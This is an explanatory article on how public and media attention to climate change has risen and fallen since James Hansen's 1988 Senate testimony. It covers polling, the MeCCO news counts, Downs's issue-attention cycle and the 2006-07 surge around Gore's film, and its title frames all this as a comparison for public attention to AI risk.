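# Public attention to climate change since 1988, and what it suggests about attention to AI risk

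## How is public attention to climate change measured?

Climate change is the warming of the Earth since the nineteenth century and the resulting changes in weather, ice and sea level. Burning coal, oil and gas is the main cause. Scientists had studied it for decades before 1988, when the American climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the warming had begun. In the same year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed the science ever since. Global warming became news, and attention to it has risen and fallen since then. It peaked again around 2007, when the IPCC published a major report a year after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Later peaks came during the Copenhagen summit of 2009, the youth strikes of 2019 and the Glasgow summit of 2021. (Both summits were COPs, the yearly conferences of the countries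 that signed the UN climate convention.) Attention fell after each peak, even though the warming continued.

Climate change since 1988 provides nearly forty years of evidence on how the public treats a slow-moving danger. That makes it an obvious comparison for AI risk, the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. AI risk has a much shorter history as a public issue. But "attention" can mean several things, and they do not always rise and fall together.

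### Four measures of attention

Salience is the general term for how prominent an issue is in the news and in people's minds at a given time. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use indirect measures.

The most common stand-in for public attention is media attention, the number or share of news items that mention an issue. The data are easy to get because newspaper archives go back decades, but they reflect public attention only indirectly. Other things being equal, the more coverage an issue gets, the more important it seems to the audience, an effect communication researchers call agenda setting. Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2012) start from this effect in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, a comparison of 27 countries. They add that pages and airtime are finite, so an outlet can cover only a few issues at once.

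Worry is how concerned people say they are when a pollster names the issue. The longest American series comes from the polling company Gallup and goes back to 1989. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change, 22% a fair amount, 12% only a little and 23% not at all. The "great deal" figure has ranged from 25% in 2011 to 46% in 2020. Gallup runs this poll only once a year, in March, so it misses any rise in concern that fades before the next poll. Recent winter weather may also affect the answers. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when solid majorities of Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share worrying a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before.

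Issue priority is how high people rank an issue against others, or whether they name it unprompted. Gallup (2026) also asks an open question about the most important problem facing the country today. In March, on the same dates that produced the 44% figure, the share who named the environment, pollution or climate change was too small to report as a whole percentage. From April to July it was 1%. Many people named more than one problem (the March answers add up to 133%), so a one-answer limit doesn't explain the low share.

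People can sincerely worry about climate change without naming it as the country's most important problem. Suppose a pollster asks a voter, Maria, how much she worries about climate change, and she says "a great deal". She has read about the heatwaves and thinks about what her daughter will live through. Ten minutes later the pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem. Her rent went up in January and her father is waiting for an operation, so she says the cost of living and health care. Both answers are honest, because she could worry about any number of issues but had to weigh them against each other to say which mattered most.

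Poll results depend heavily on how much the question makes issues compete. In the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 35% of registered voters said global warming would be "very important" to their vote in the 2026 congressional election. When asked to pick their single most important issue, 1% chose it, which placed it 17th out of 25. In the April 2026 round of the same survey series, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of registered voters wanted the president and Congress to treat global warming as a high or very high priority. This is a rating rather than a ranking, since a voter can call every issue a high priority. The same is true of Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), in which 39% of adults called climate change a very big problem and 74% said so of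 money in politics.

Pollsters can also change how they ask a question partway through a series. Until June 2025, the polling firm YouGov had people rate each issue first and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since then, it has shown them the whole list at once. A sudden change in YouGov's results at that date may therefore reflect the new format rather than a shift in public opinion.

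The last of the four measures is online search interest, or how often people look an issue up. The usual source is Google Trends, whose figures start in 2004. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the result so that the highest point equals 100. A score of 50 therefore means half the peak share, and doesn't show how many people searched. Search data have the great advantage of recording something people did without a pollster prompting them. But they are little help in working out why people searched, because a pupil doing homework and a sceptic looking for counter-arguments are counted in the same way.

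### How MeCCO counts climate news

Reports that climate coverage is up or down usually rely on data from one project, the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO). It began at the University of Oxford in 2007 and has been based at the University of Colorado Boulder since 2009. According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), 30 researchers at 15 institutions monitor 131 newspaper, radio and television sources in 59 countries and 14 languages.

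The team picks outlets for geographic spread, high circulation and reliable access to their archives, as its leader, Max Boykoff, explained in CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*. It then searches commercial news databases for "climate change" or "global warming", or the nearest equivalents in other languages, such as *cambio climático* or *calentamiento global* in Spanish. MeCCO's *US Television Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (2026), for example, uses LexisNexis, ProQuest and Factiva. The team adds up the matching items by month and region and publishes the totals.

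The world newspaper series, *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming* (Aoyagi, Appelgren and colleagues, 2026), begins in January 2004. Two American series, one for newspapers and one for television, begin in 2000. The newspaper series covers the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and the *Los Angeles Times* (Boykoff, Bruns and colleagues, 2026). The television series covers ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, MSNBC, NBC and PBS, according to MeCCO's monthly summary *Windfall war profits* (2026).

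Counting two phrases has drawbacks, which the journalist Chris Mooney discussed with the people who run the project in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025). The method gives an opinion column the same weight as a news report, and would do the same for an article about a football club that mentions climate change once in its last paragraph. It also misses articles that use other words. James Painter of the Reuters Institute at Oxford told Mooney that much recent British coverage concerns "net zero", the national target of cancelling out all remaining greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and that some of these articles contain neither search phrase. A change of vocabulary could therefore explain part of the British decline.

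Rogelio Fernández Reyes, a member of the MeCCO team, gave one estimate of how much the search misses in a reply to Mooney. Adding terms such as "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "greenhouse gases" changed the count for Spanish newspapers by 11.9% over the years 2000 to 2024. That is modest, though it covers only articles that use some recognisable climate term. For measuring trends, the share of articles missed matters less than whether that share is growing. If the search missed a steady tenth of all articles every year, the counts would be a little too low, but the trend would look the same.

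MeCCO also leaves out social media, newsletters and specialist non-profit outlets, where some climate journalism has moved, and it has no sources in Mandarin or Swahili. Its monthly figures can change sharply. American television coverage, for example, rose 168% in January 2025 alone. The COPs usually fall late in the year and tend to push coverage up, so comparing a month with the same month in earlier years is safer than comparing it with the month before. Still, Mike Schäfer, lead author of the 27-country study, told Mooney he did not think there was a better dataset with the same coverage and length.

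### When the newspaper shrinks

The most serious limit is that MeCCO publishes raw counts. It does not adjust them for how much the outlets print in total, and newspapers have been shrinking.

Suppose a newspaper prints 50,000 articles in a year, and 1,000 of them, or 2%, mention climate change. Five years later, after two rounds of layoffs, it prints 30,000 articles, and 600 of them mention climate change. The count has fallen by 40%, but the share is still 2%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If 750 of the 30,000 articles mentioned climate change, the count would have fallen by 25% while the share rose to 2.5%.

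The number of climate articles measures how much climate journalism exists, but their share of all articles is a better measure of how prominent the issue is. Schäfer and colleagues define issue attention in this relative way.

Some researchers have measured climate coverage as a share of all articles published. The University of Hamburg's *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change* did this for ten American and nine German outlets, counting articles that contained climate terms. The share stayed well below 3% in the United States and well below 2% in Germany. It was high from 2007 to 2009, lower from 2010 to 2017, and higher again from 2018. The same waves appear after adjusting for total output, which is reassuring for the older part of the record. These shares don't show how much of the fall since 2021 comes from newspapers publishing fewer articles.

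Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) cites a preprint with a lower figure, which puts climate journalism at 0.55% of the reporting of top American news organisations, with only minor variation over 40 years. Such shares depend on the choice of outlets and on what qualifies as a climate article, as the gap between 0.55% and the Hamburg ceiling shows. The peaks in coverage can still be real even if the share varies little, because a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% would double the coverage while adding only four articles in every thousand.

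### Reading the years before 2000

Neither the world series nor the American ones reach back to 1988, so evidence of the first peak comes from older counts, many of which Schäfer and colleagues collected in an overview. McComas and Shanahan counted articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995. They found very little until 1987, a sharp increase in 1988, a peak in 1989 and then a decline until 1994. A longer count of the *New York Times* alone, by Liu and colleagues, also shows a steep increase in 1988. In Britain, by contrast, broadsheet coverage first increased in 1990, while German coverage rose after 1987 to a peak in 1992.

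These counts cannot be combined with MeCCO's into a single series. Several included the search terms "greenhouse effect" or "greenhouse", which were common at the time but which MeCCO does not use, and most covered only a handful of newspapers. They are good evidence of when coverage rose and fell, but not of whether the 1989 peak was half or a tenth the size of the 2021 peak.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

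The best-known account of why attention behaves like this predates the climate debate. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. The second stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often after a dramatic event, when people are frightened but confident that the country can fix the problem soon. In the third, they begin to realise that significant progress would require both money and sacrifices by large groups, because millions benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, intense interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the threat and others get bored, while a newer issue is usually starting to attract attention. In the post-problem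 stage, the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs's central claim is that interest fades as people see what a solution would require of them, while the problem remains largely unsolved.

Downs was writing about American domestic issues, and he did not think all of them went through the cycle. He thought it was likely for problems that do not cause most people much direct suffering, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting to watch. He also expected that agencies and programmes founded at the height of interest would usually outlive it, and that an issue that had been through the cycle would keep a higher average level of attention than one the public had yet to discover. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) supported part of this, finding that organisational activity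 in American government peaked during or just after the height of public concern.

Article counts can show that interest rose and fell, but not whether it fell for the reason Downs gave. The curve would look much the same whether the public was put off by the cost, bored, or distracted by a war, so testing his claim requires evidence about what people believed and when.

### Peaks and troughs, 1988 to 2026

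The table tracks media attention. A peak is a period of high attention and a trough is the low period after it, so both are relative to the periods around them. For example, MeCCO (2020) found that newspaper coverage in September 2020 was 34% to 57% below the previous September in every region except North America. Yet 2020 as a whole ranks eighth in the world series, ahead of every year from 2010 to 2018. Ranks are out of the 22 years from 2004 to 2025. World totals also hide regional differences. Coverage in Africa and Latin America reached its highest point in late 2022, a year after coverage in Europe and North America.

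| Years | Phase | What the counts show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1989 | Peak | Sharp rise in two leading US newspapers in 1988, highest count in 1989 | Schäfer and colleagues |
| 1990–1996 | Trough | Decline in the same two papers until 1994; lesser peaks in 1990 and 1992 in a wider US count | Schäfer and colleagues |
| 1997 | Lesser peak | One of the most-covered years in US news between 1988 and 2004 | Schäfer and colleagues |
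| 2001–2002 | Lesser peak | Again among the most-covered years in US news; British broadsheets peak in 2001 | Schäfer and colleagues |
| 2003 | Trough | Low point for US television news | Schäfer and colleagues |
| 2006–2007 | Peak | 2007 ranks 5th | MeCCO |
| 2008 | Dip | Ranks 9th | MeCCO |
| 2009 | Peak | Ranks 6th | MeCCO |
| 2010–2017 | Trough | Lower share of articles in US and German outlets | University of Hamburg |
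| 2019 | Peak | Ranks 4th | MeCCO |
| 2020 | Trough | Ranks 8th | MeCCO |
| 2021 | Peak | Ranks 1st | MeCCO |
| 2022–2026 | Decline | 2025 ranks 10th; January to August 2026 is 25% below the same months of 2025 | MeCCO |

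## Why did global warming become news in 1988, and why did attention fade?

### Early warnings

By the end of the 1970s, most climate researchers expected carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to warm the Earth, with the effect probably becoming obvious around 2000, and a few had begun telling the public. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), the subject first reached the front page of the *New York Times* in 1981, after James Hansen sent the paper's science writer an article that *Science* was about to publish. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that the coming rise in temperature could be catastrophic. Within days the National Academy of Sciences issued a much less alarming report, and national television covered the disagreement.

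This first, small rise in interest ended before the larger one in 1988. By 1984 the number of books and articles about warming was falling, and many activists had turned from the environment to nuclear weapons.

Polls from these years show how little of it reached the public. In 1981, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. In 1986, two in five said so in a Cambridge Reports poll, one of several collected in Kasperson's *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*. When interviewers explained the problem, 24% called it very serious, twice the share in 1982. But when pollsters asked people in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to volunteer their environmental concerns, climate change did not come up. Around New Year 1988, 33% of respondents to a Roper poll rated the greenhouse effect very serious, which placed it 24th out of 28 environmental hazards.

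Members of Congress had heard the warnings too. The geochemist Wallace Broecker testified in January 1987, but newspapers were busy covering a severe winter storm and did not quote him. Hansen testified in 1986 and again on a rainy day in November 1987, but reporters paid little attention.

### The hearing of 23 June 1988

By June 1988 much of the United States was in drought. Crops were failing, and the Mississippi had fallen so low that barges could not move. Hansen had told the staff of Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, that the November hearing would have worked better in hot weather. They held the next one in summer, on a day when it was around 100°F (38°C) in Washington.

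Accounts differ on how far Wirth planned for the heat. He told PBS in 2007 that he had opened the hearing room's windows the night before so that the air conditioning would fail. He later retracted this, and in 2015 the *Washington Post* concluded that a bill's timetable had determined the date. But *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the published source notes to a book on climate denial, quotes the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who wrote in 1989 that Wirth had picked the day months ahead because it was the anniversary of the hottest ever recorded in Washington. One of Wirth's aides, David Harwood, also told Grist in 2008 that the office had tried to work out when the city would be really hot. Wirth's office probably did choose a summer date deliberately, but the story about the windows shouldn't be treated as fact.

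Nobody disputes that Hansen and Wirth prepared the press. Hansen writes in a draft memoir chapter, *1988* (Hansen 2021), that he phoned the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance the day before he testified to make sure of good coverage, because he was going to make "a pretty strong statement". Wirth read the testimony in advance and moved Hansen to the front of the witness list. Fifteen television cameras were in the room. Before Hansen spoke, Senator Dale Bumpers said the testimony ought to make headlines in every American newspaper the next morning.

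The testimony itself, which survives as Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, made three points:

1. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since instrumental measurements began.
2. The warming was now large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
3. In computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already large enough to start changing the probability of extreme events such as summer heatwaves.

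The most famous number of the day was 99%, Hansen's confidence that the warming was a real trend. Global temperature normally varies around its average by about 0.13°C from year to year. By 1988 the Earth was about 0.4°C above its average for 1950 to 1980, three times the usual variation, and Hansen put the probability of that happening by chance at about 1%. He gave no percentage for the cause of the warming, but the Associated Press (1988) reported only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases, and the *New York Times* applied the 99% to the cause as well.

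Hansen told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". He claimed instead that hot summers were becoming more likely. In his model, the chance of a hot summer in Washington rose from 33% to somewhere between 55% and 70% by the 1990s, where "hot" meant as warm as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980. Three days later, on a Sunday television programme, he tried to explain this with two large dice. One had two red sides for hot summers, and the other, for the climate at the end of the century, had four. A single red roll could come from either die, so you need many rolls to tell which one you are holding.

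The Associated Press put Hansen's caveat in its first sentence, but few other outlets were as careful. Hansen recalled that most stories, including television newscasts, said he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, and his local paper in New Jersey ran a subheading saying so. More than two months later, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Greenhouse Effect’* (1988) described him as having told Congress that the two might be linked. So the drought drew attention to Hansen's warning even though he had said that the drought was not evidence. This helped him in the short run, but Schneider worried that people who had learned to connect warming with one dry summer would drop the idea in the next cold, wet season.

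As the hearing broke up, Hansen used a line he had written for the press and nearly forgotten, telling reporters that it was time to "stop waffling so much" and accept the evidence. The next morning, the *New York Times* printed the quotation on its front page under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate".

### From news to public concern

Other events that summer kept global warming in the news. A scientific conference in Toronto called for immediate cuts in greenhouse gases, Yellowstone National Park burned, and Hurricane Gilbert struck. American newspapers published about ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. In the *Readers' Guide*, an index of popular magazines, the number of articles on climate tripled between spring and autumn. The comic strips "Calvin and Hobbes" and "Dick Tracy" also mentioned warming, which suggests that cartoonists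 expected readers to understand the reference.

By September, 58% of Americans recalled hearing or reading about the greenhouse effect. (Grist gives 68% for the months after the hearing.) Most accounts compare this with 38% in 1981, but a Cambridge Reports poll found that awareness had barely changed by 1986, so nearly all of the 20-point rise came in the next two years. The polls came from different firms, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

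Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills in 1988, but none became law. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

Concern rose along with awareness, but only partly because of the summer of 1988. Cambridge Reports found that the share of Americans who saw the greenhouse effect as a large threat rose more between 1987 and 1989 than the share for any other environmental problem. Worry about environmental problems of all kinds was also rising, however, and some of the new concern about warming was part of that general alarm. Hazardous waste, pollution and pesticides still ranked well ahead of the greenhouse effect.

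### Was it the drought or the coverage?

Two sociologists, Sheldon Ungar and Allan Mazur, offered explanations that are still the usual starting points. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) argued that the drought created a "social scare". Scientists, campaigners and politicians are always competing for limited public attention to the problems they raise. On Ungar's account, environmental claims get that attention when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events", because the events make people receptive. Policy scholars call an event like the drought a focusing event, meaning one that draws attention to a problem by making it visible. Once fear of the event subsides, people become less receptive, whether or not the underlying problem has improved.

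Ungar's evidence is a fairly good comparison over time. Hansen gave Congress much the same message in 1986, in November 1987 and in June 1988. The science had changed only a little, but by June 1988 people could feel the heat and see the crops dying.

Much besides the drought was different in 1988. *Climate change and journalistic norms* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2007) also lists a public warning from the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, the Toronto conference, the founding of the IPCC and a presidential election. The press had also had more warning than usual. The public had just learned from the hole in the ozone layer, which British scientists reported in 1985, that industrial chemicals could damage the atmosphere very quickly, and many people confused ozone depletion with global warming. We cannot tell from one summer how much of the reaction was due to the drought, though it is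 hard to imagine the same reaction if June had been cool.

Mazur's "quantity of coverage theory", as the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Climate Science summarises it, holds that public concern and government action on a problem rise and fall with the amount of media coverage. Mazur and Lee (1993) studied how the global environment got into American national news in the late 1980s. They concluded that the *New York Times* and a few other large organisations, together with their sources, had put it on the national agenda without anyone planning to. Several problems with separate constituencies, among them the ozone hole, rainforest destruction and global warming, became major stories at about the same time, and each drew attention to the others. This would explain why concern about environmental problems in general rose.

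Mazur (1998) compares years of heavy coverage, 1987 to 1990, with years of light coverage, 1992 to 1996. Experts had known about the hazards long before the first period. Coverage did not recover in the second, even though warming intensified and the Clinton administration was at least ostensibly sympathetic. The size of the problem therefore does not determine how much attention it gets.

That is persuasive, but it doesn't show that coverage causes concern. Editors respond to what their readers care about, and a drought could alarm both at the same time. Mazur's theory also needs a separate explanation for why coverage rises in the first place, such as Ungar's drought. The two accounts are compatible for 1988 but differ more over the decline, which Ungar attributes to an audience that had calmed down and Mazur to news organisations that had turned to other subjects. Mazur even speculated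 that American outlets dropped the global environment after 1991 because the *New York Times* had lost interest in it. Philip Shabecoff, who wrote the front-page story about Hansen, left the paper at about that time. But Mazur admitted that he could not tell whether the *Times* was leading other newsrooms or following them.

### How the coverage changed

The content of the articles changed along with their number. Trumbo (1996), in *Constructing climate change*, analysed a decade of coverage in five national American newspapers, recording whom each article quoted and how it framed the issue, meaning which aspect it emphasised. Scientists tended to appear in articles about the problem and its causes, and politicians and interest groups in those about remedies and about who was right or wrong. As the issue became more political, reporters relied less on scientists. Trumbo used these changes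 to divide the decade into three phases.

Leading American newspapers shifted in the same way, according to the American Institute of Physics history. Before 1988, about three-quarters of their articles on climate change described the problem and its causes. By the early 1990s, more than half dealt with proposed policies or moral judgments. The share of articles about science can fall without their number falling. Something like this happened in 1988, when the number of science stories held up and most of the additional stories were about politics.

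McComas and Shanahan (1999) counted articles on global warming in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995 and compared their content at each stage of the cycle. The articles focused more on dangers and consequences while coverage was rising. They gave more attention to disagreement among scientists once coverage had levelled off, and to the economics of dealing with warming during the plateau and the decline.

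This looks a lot like the middle stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle. But politics already dominated the coverage in 1988, when the number of articles was climbing steeply, so a shift from science to politics isn't by itself a sign of fading interest. Articles about the cost of cutting emissions also don't show that readers became discouraged.

Boykoff and Boykoff reject the Downs model altogether. They question whether it can explain the renewed coverage of 1997, 2001–2002 and 2004, and whether "spasmodic", Downs's word for later revivals of interest, fairly describes those years. This is a bit harsh, since Downs did expect revivals. Their better point is that he gave no way to predict when they would come. Boykoff and Boykoff look instead at what journalists consider news, namely conflict between identifiable people, drama and novelty.

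### Smaller peaks, 1990 to 2005

Boykoff and Boykoff collected 4,887 articles from four leading American newspapers and 293 evening news segments from ABC, CBS and NBC, covering 1988 to 2004. The segments average fewer than six per network per year. Coverage was highest in 1990, 1992, 1997, 2001–2002 and 2004.

Counts differ on when the first wave of attention peaked. Monthly attention spiked in the summer of 1988, but annual totals kept rising until 1989 in the two newspapers that McComas and Shanahan studied, and until 1990 in Boykoff and Boykoff's wider set. The Oxford encyclopedia places the peak of the whole "endangered earth" period at about Earth Day, in April 1990.

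The IPCC published its first report that year, but newspapers gave it far less attention than the argument around it. Scientists such as Hansen and Schneider now faced regular opponents, including the physicist S. Fred Singer and the climatologist Patrick Michaels. John Sununu, President Bush's chief of staff, distrusted the climate models and became a leading figure in the coverage. One environmental group started a newsletter called "Sununews", illustrated with a drawing of him holding a chainsaw.

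The main occasion for coverage in 1992 was the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments launched the UN climate convention. In the weeks before, American reporters focused on whether President Bush would attend. He agreed to go only after negotiators accepted the American position on global warming, and the *Washington Post* described the episode as a game of diplomatic "chicken". The summit drew 115 heads of state.

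Coverage then declined until Kyoto. In 1995, governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, but the American media largely ignored the agreement. Late that year, the IPCC reported for the first time that humans were probably warming the planet. According to the American Institute of Physics, this was front-page news in many countries, but Boykoff and Boykoff count the mid-1990s among the "slow years" for the American press. Both accounts can be true, because a day of front-page stories adds little to a year's total coverage.

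The Kyoto conference of December 1997 had more to offer reporters. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that exempted developing countries, and opponents with oil-industry money spent $13 million on television advertisements. The number of television stories about warming went from about a dozen between July and September to well over 200 between October and December. (This count must include many more programmes than the three evening newscasts.)

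That autumn also tests Mazur's theory that concern follows the quantity of coverage. Coverage rose more than tenfold and then fell back just as quickly, but concern did not rise. Overall opinion hardly changed, although Democrats and Republicans moved further apart. Mazur could reply that three months is too short, or that few people were watching, since only about 10% of Americans said they were following the news on global warming very closely. Even so, the result is hard to explain by the quantity of coverage. In 1988 people had heard the news for the first time, during a drought, whereas by 1997 much of it was an argument between politicians.

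The last of these smaller peaks was similar. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and the resulting dispute with European governments kept coverage going into 2002. Television coverage reached a low point in 2003, but coverage rose in 2004, when Russia ratified the protocol, which allowed it to take effect. *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about abrupt climate change, also came out that year, and CBS used it to open a report on the scientific debate.

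### Why attention faded

Weather probably explains why the spike of summer 1988 ended, since the heat broke and the following winter was cold. Kasperson expected attention to oscillate because people can't perceive a slow change in averages, so the media would take up the cause in years of extreme weather and drop it in ordinary ones. Weather explains less of the longer decline, because the annual counts stayed high until 1990 or later, well after the drought. More warming didn't bring the attention back either. The year 1998 was the hottest on record at the time, but it is not among Boykoff and Boykoff's peaks. A record global average seems to increase coverage much less than a drought in the country where the newspapers are.

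Competition from other news fits the timing better. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by then the American economy was in recession. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worry about one threat leaves less for others, and newspapers have finite space. Earlier history is consistent with this. Fear of nuclear war pushed warming aside around 1984, and activists had energy for the environment again when the Cold War was ending. But nobody in this literature has measured how much climate coverage the Gulf crisis or the recession displaced, so the argument rests on plausible timing.

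Other stories displaced climate change more easily because there was little new to report about it. Scientists in 1995 were saying much the same thing as in 1988, though with more confidence, and editors dislike printing the same thing twice. Between 1990 and 2004, coverage rose when politicians met, fought or walked out. Reports and preparatory talks did little to raise it, even when they mattered more. This pattern across five peaks is the best available evidence on why coverage fell, and it favours the explanation that news values made attention depend on dramatic events.

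The scientific dispute, which organised opponents of regulation did much to promote, is a poor explanation for the drop in coverage, although some people blame it. Journalists like to report conflict. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute part of the 1990 peak to the sceptics, and they think there would have been even less coverage in the mid-1990s without them. If the dispute did any damage, it more likely reduced people's concern. In earlier work, Boykoff and Boykoff found that 52.7% of articles in leading American newspapers over 15 years gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explained the warming, which must have left many readers unsure what scientists thought.

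The remaining explanation is the cost of cutting emissions, which is the one Downs would have given. McComas and Shanahan found more discussion of economics as coverage declined. But the Kyoto debate was largely about costs, and coverage rose sharply. Costs seem to be newsworthy when a government is about to make a decision. They may still have reduced the public's interest, as Downs would expect, but the lack of dramatic events is enough to explain the fall in coverage.

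## What caused the surge of 2006 and 2007?

Late in 2006, newspapers around the world began to publish far more about climate change, and they kept it up for three years. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans in 2005, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Within a year of the film's release came the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, and the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report. Popular accounts often credit the film, but so much happened in those two years that it is easy to find an event near any peak in coverage and call it the cause.

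### What came first

Coverage was already growing before the film opened. *Attention to Climate Change in British Newspapers in Three Attention Cycles (1997-2017)* (Saunders, Grasso and Hedges, 2018) found a noticeable jump in 2005 in all four newspapers it studied. Boykoff and Mansfield counted articles in British tabloids and found a peak that June and July, which they linked to a meeting of the G8 (a group of large industrial economies) and to the European market in emissions permits. According to the American Institute of Physics, the US media began around 2005 to report clearly that scientists had settled the argument over global warming.

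The table lists the main events alongside the coverage. The "worldwide jump" comes from the 27-country study by Schäfer and colleagues, and the "worldwide peak" comes from monthly counts from 112 newspapers that Saunders and colleagues cite.

| Date | Event | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | G8 summit at Gleneagles in Scotland | Peak in British tabloids in June and July |
| August 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | US and Swedish newspapers already increasing their coverage |
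| June 2006 | *An Inconvenient Truth* opens across the US | Worldwide jump still some months away |
| October 2006 | Stern Review | Worldwide jump begins around now; British tabloids peak between September and November |
| February 2007 | IPCC report, first part | High, but no worldwide peak |
| April 2007 | IPCC report, second part | Worldwide peak |
| May 2007 | IPCC report, third part | No worldwide peak |
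| July 2007 | Live Earth concerts | Worldwide peak |
| October 2007 | Nobel Peace Prize for Gore and the IPCC | No worldwide peak |
| November 2007 | IPCC report, final summary | Worldwide peak |
| December 2007 | COP in Bali | Peaks in many countries |

So Katrina came well before the main rise, the film and the Stern Review came shortly before it or as it began, and the IPCC report came when coverage was already high. The Nobel Prize came too late to have caused the rise. It brought the film renewed attention, according to the encyclopedia entry *Media Influences*, but was probably more a result of the surge than a cause.

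Katrina's effect is hard to assess because none of these studies measured it separately. The hurricane came too late to explain the British peak of that summer, and more than a year before the worldwide jump. It may have made Americans more receptive to Gore's film, but this is untested.

### What the film did to its audience

*An Inconvenient Truth* is a documentary built around a slide show that former US vice president Al Gore had been giving for years. Most of it explains that the climate is changing and describes the possible consequences. It ends with a general call to action, and the practical suggestions (drive less, change a light bulb, plant a tree) appear only during the credits.

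The best test of whether *An Inconvenient Truth* changed what people did is Jacobsen's *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), which examines purchases of carbon offsets. These are payments to projects, such as tree planting, that aim to cancel out some of the buyer's own emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets that Carbonfund, an American non-profit, sold between March 2006 and March 2008, and a list of the 1,389 postal districts where the film played, then compared purchases in districts within ten miles of a screening with purchases in districts further away.

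People near the cinemas bought more offsets than people elsewhere even before the film came out, so comparing total sales in the two areas would not show the film's effect. Jacobsen instead compared how much sales changed in each area. If sales rose more near the cinemas than elsewhere in June and July 2006, and no other event affected only the nearby districts in those months, then the film is the likely reason.

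Carbonfund's offset sales near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to the other districts, with estimates ranging from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical model. The effect got smaller with distance, up to about 15 miles, as you would expect if people had to drive to see the film. It was gone by the fifth month. The offsets typically covered one year, so satisfied customers should have come back in the summer of 2007, but sales near the cinemas did not rise again. Carbonfund did not remind customers when the year was up, which may have reduced renewals.

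The 50% increase was also from a very small base. Jacobsen calculates that the film led to 182 extra offsets at Carbonfund, worth about $16,000. If every other seller had the same increase, the national total would be about 7,280 offsets, enough to cover the annual emissions of about 5,500 American households.

Surveys of viewers gave similar results. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports two studies, one of cinema-goers and one of students. Watching the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to reduce their emissions. But the students who were willing to act straight after the film had not necessarily done so a month later.

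Concern itself may fade nearly as fast. Howell surveyed British viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, at three points. Their concern and motivation rose after the film, but the increase had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Some viewers did change their behaviour. The viewers were already far more concerned than the general public before they saw the film, and the same was presumably true of many people who went to see *An Inconvenient Truth*.

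### Could so small an audience move a country?

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July. The Conversation's *Ten years on* and Jacobsen both mention this rise as possible evidence of the film's influence.

The film's audience was too small to produce that rise on its own. The film took in about $20 million in June and July. At roughly $6.50 a ticket, that is around three million people, or 1% of the population. The rise of nine percentage points represents about 20 million American adults, so even if the film had persuaded every viewer, that would explain only a small part of it. A severe heatwave also hit much of the country that July.

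Far more people heard about the film than saw it. Gore gave interviews, reviewers argued about his claims, and the film later won an Academy Award. Jacobsen's method cannot detect the effect of this publicity, because publicity that reached the whole country would have affected both groups of districts and cancelled out in the comparison. The offset study shows that seeing the film had a short-lived effect on a few people, but not whether the film mattered as a news story, which is the more important question for explaining the surge.

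A survey outside the cinemas provides slightly better evidence of this. *Attitudes towards CO2 taxation* compares opinions of the carbon tax on petrol in September and December 2006, and finds that they became much more positive. But the film and the Stern Review both came out between the two surveys, amid very heavy coverage, so the result cannot separate Gore's influence from Stern's.

### The Stern Review and the IPCC report as news

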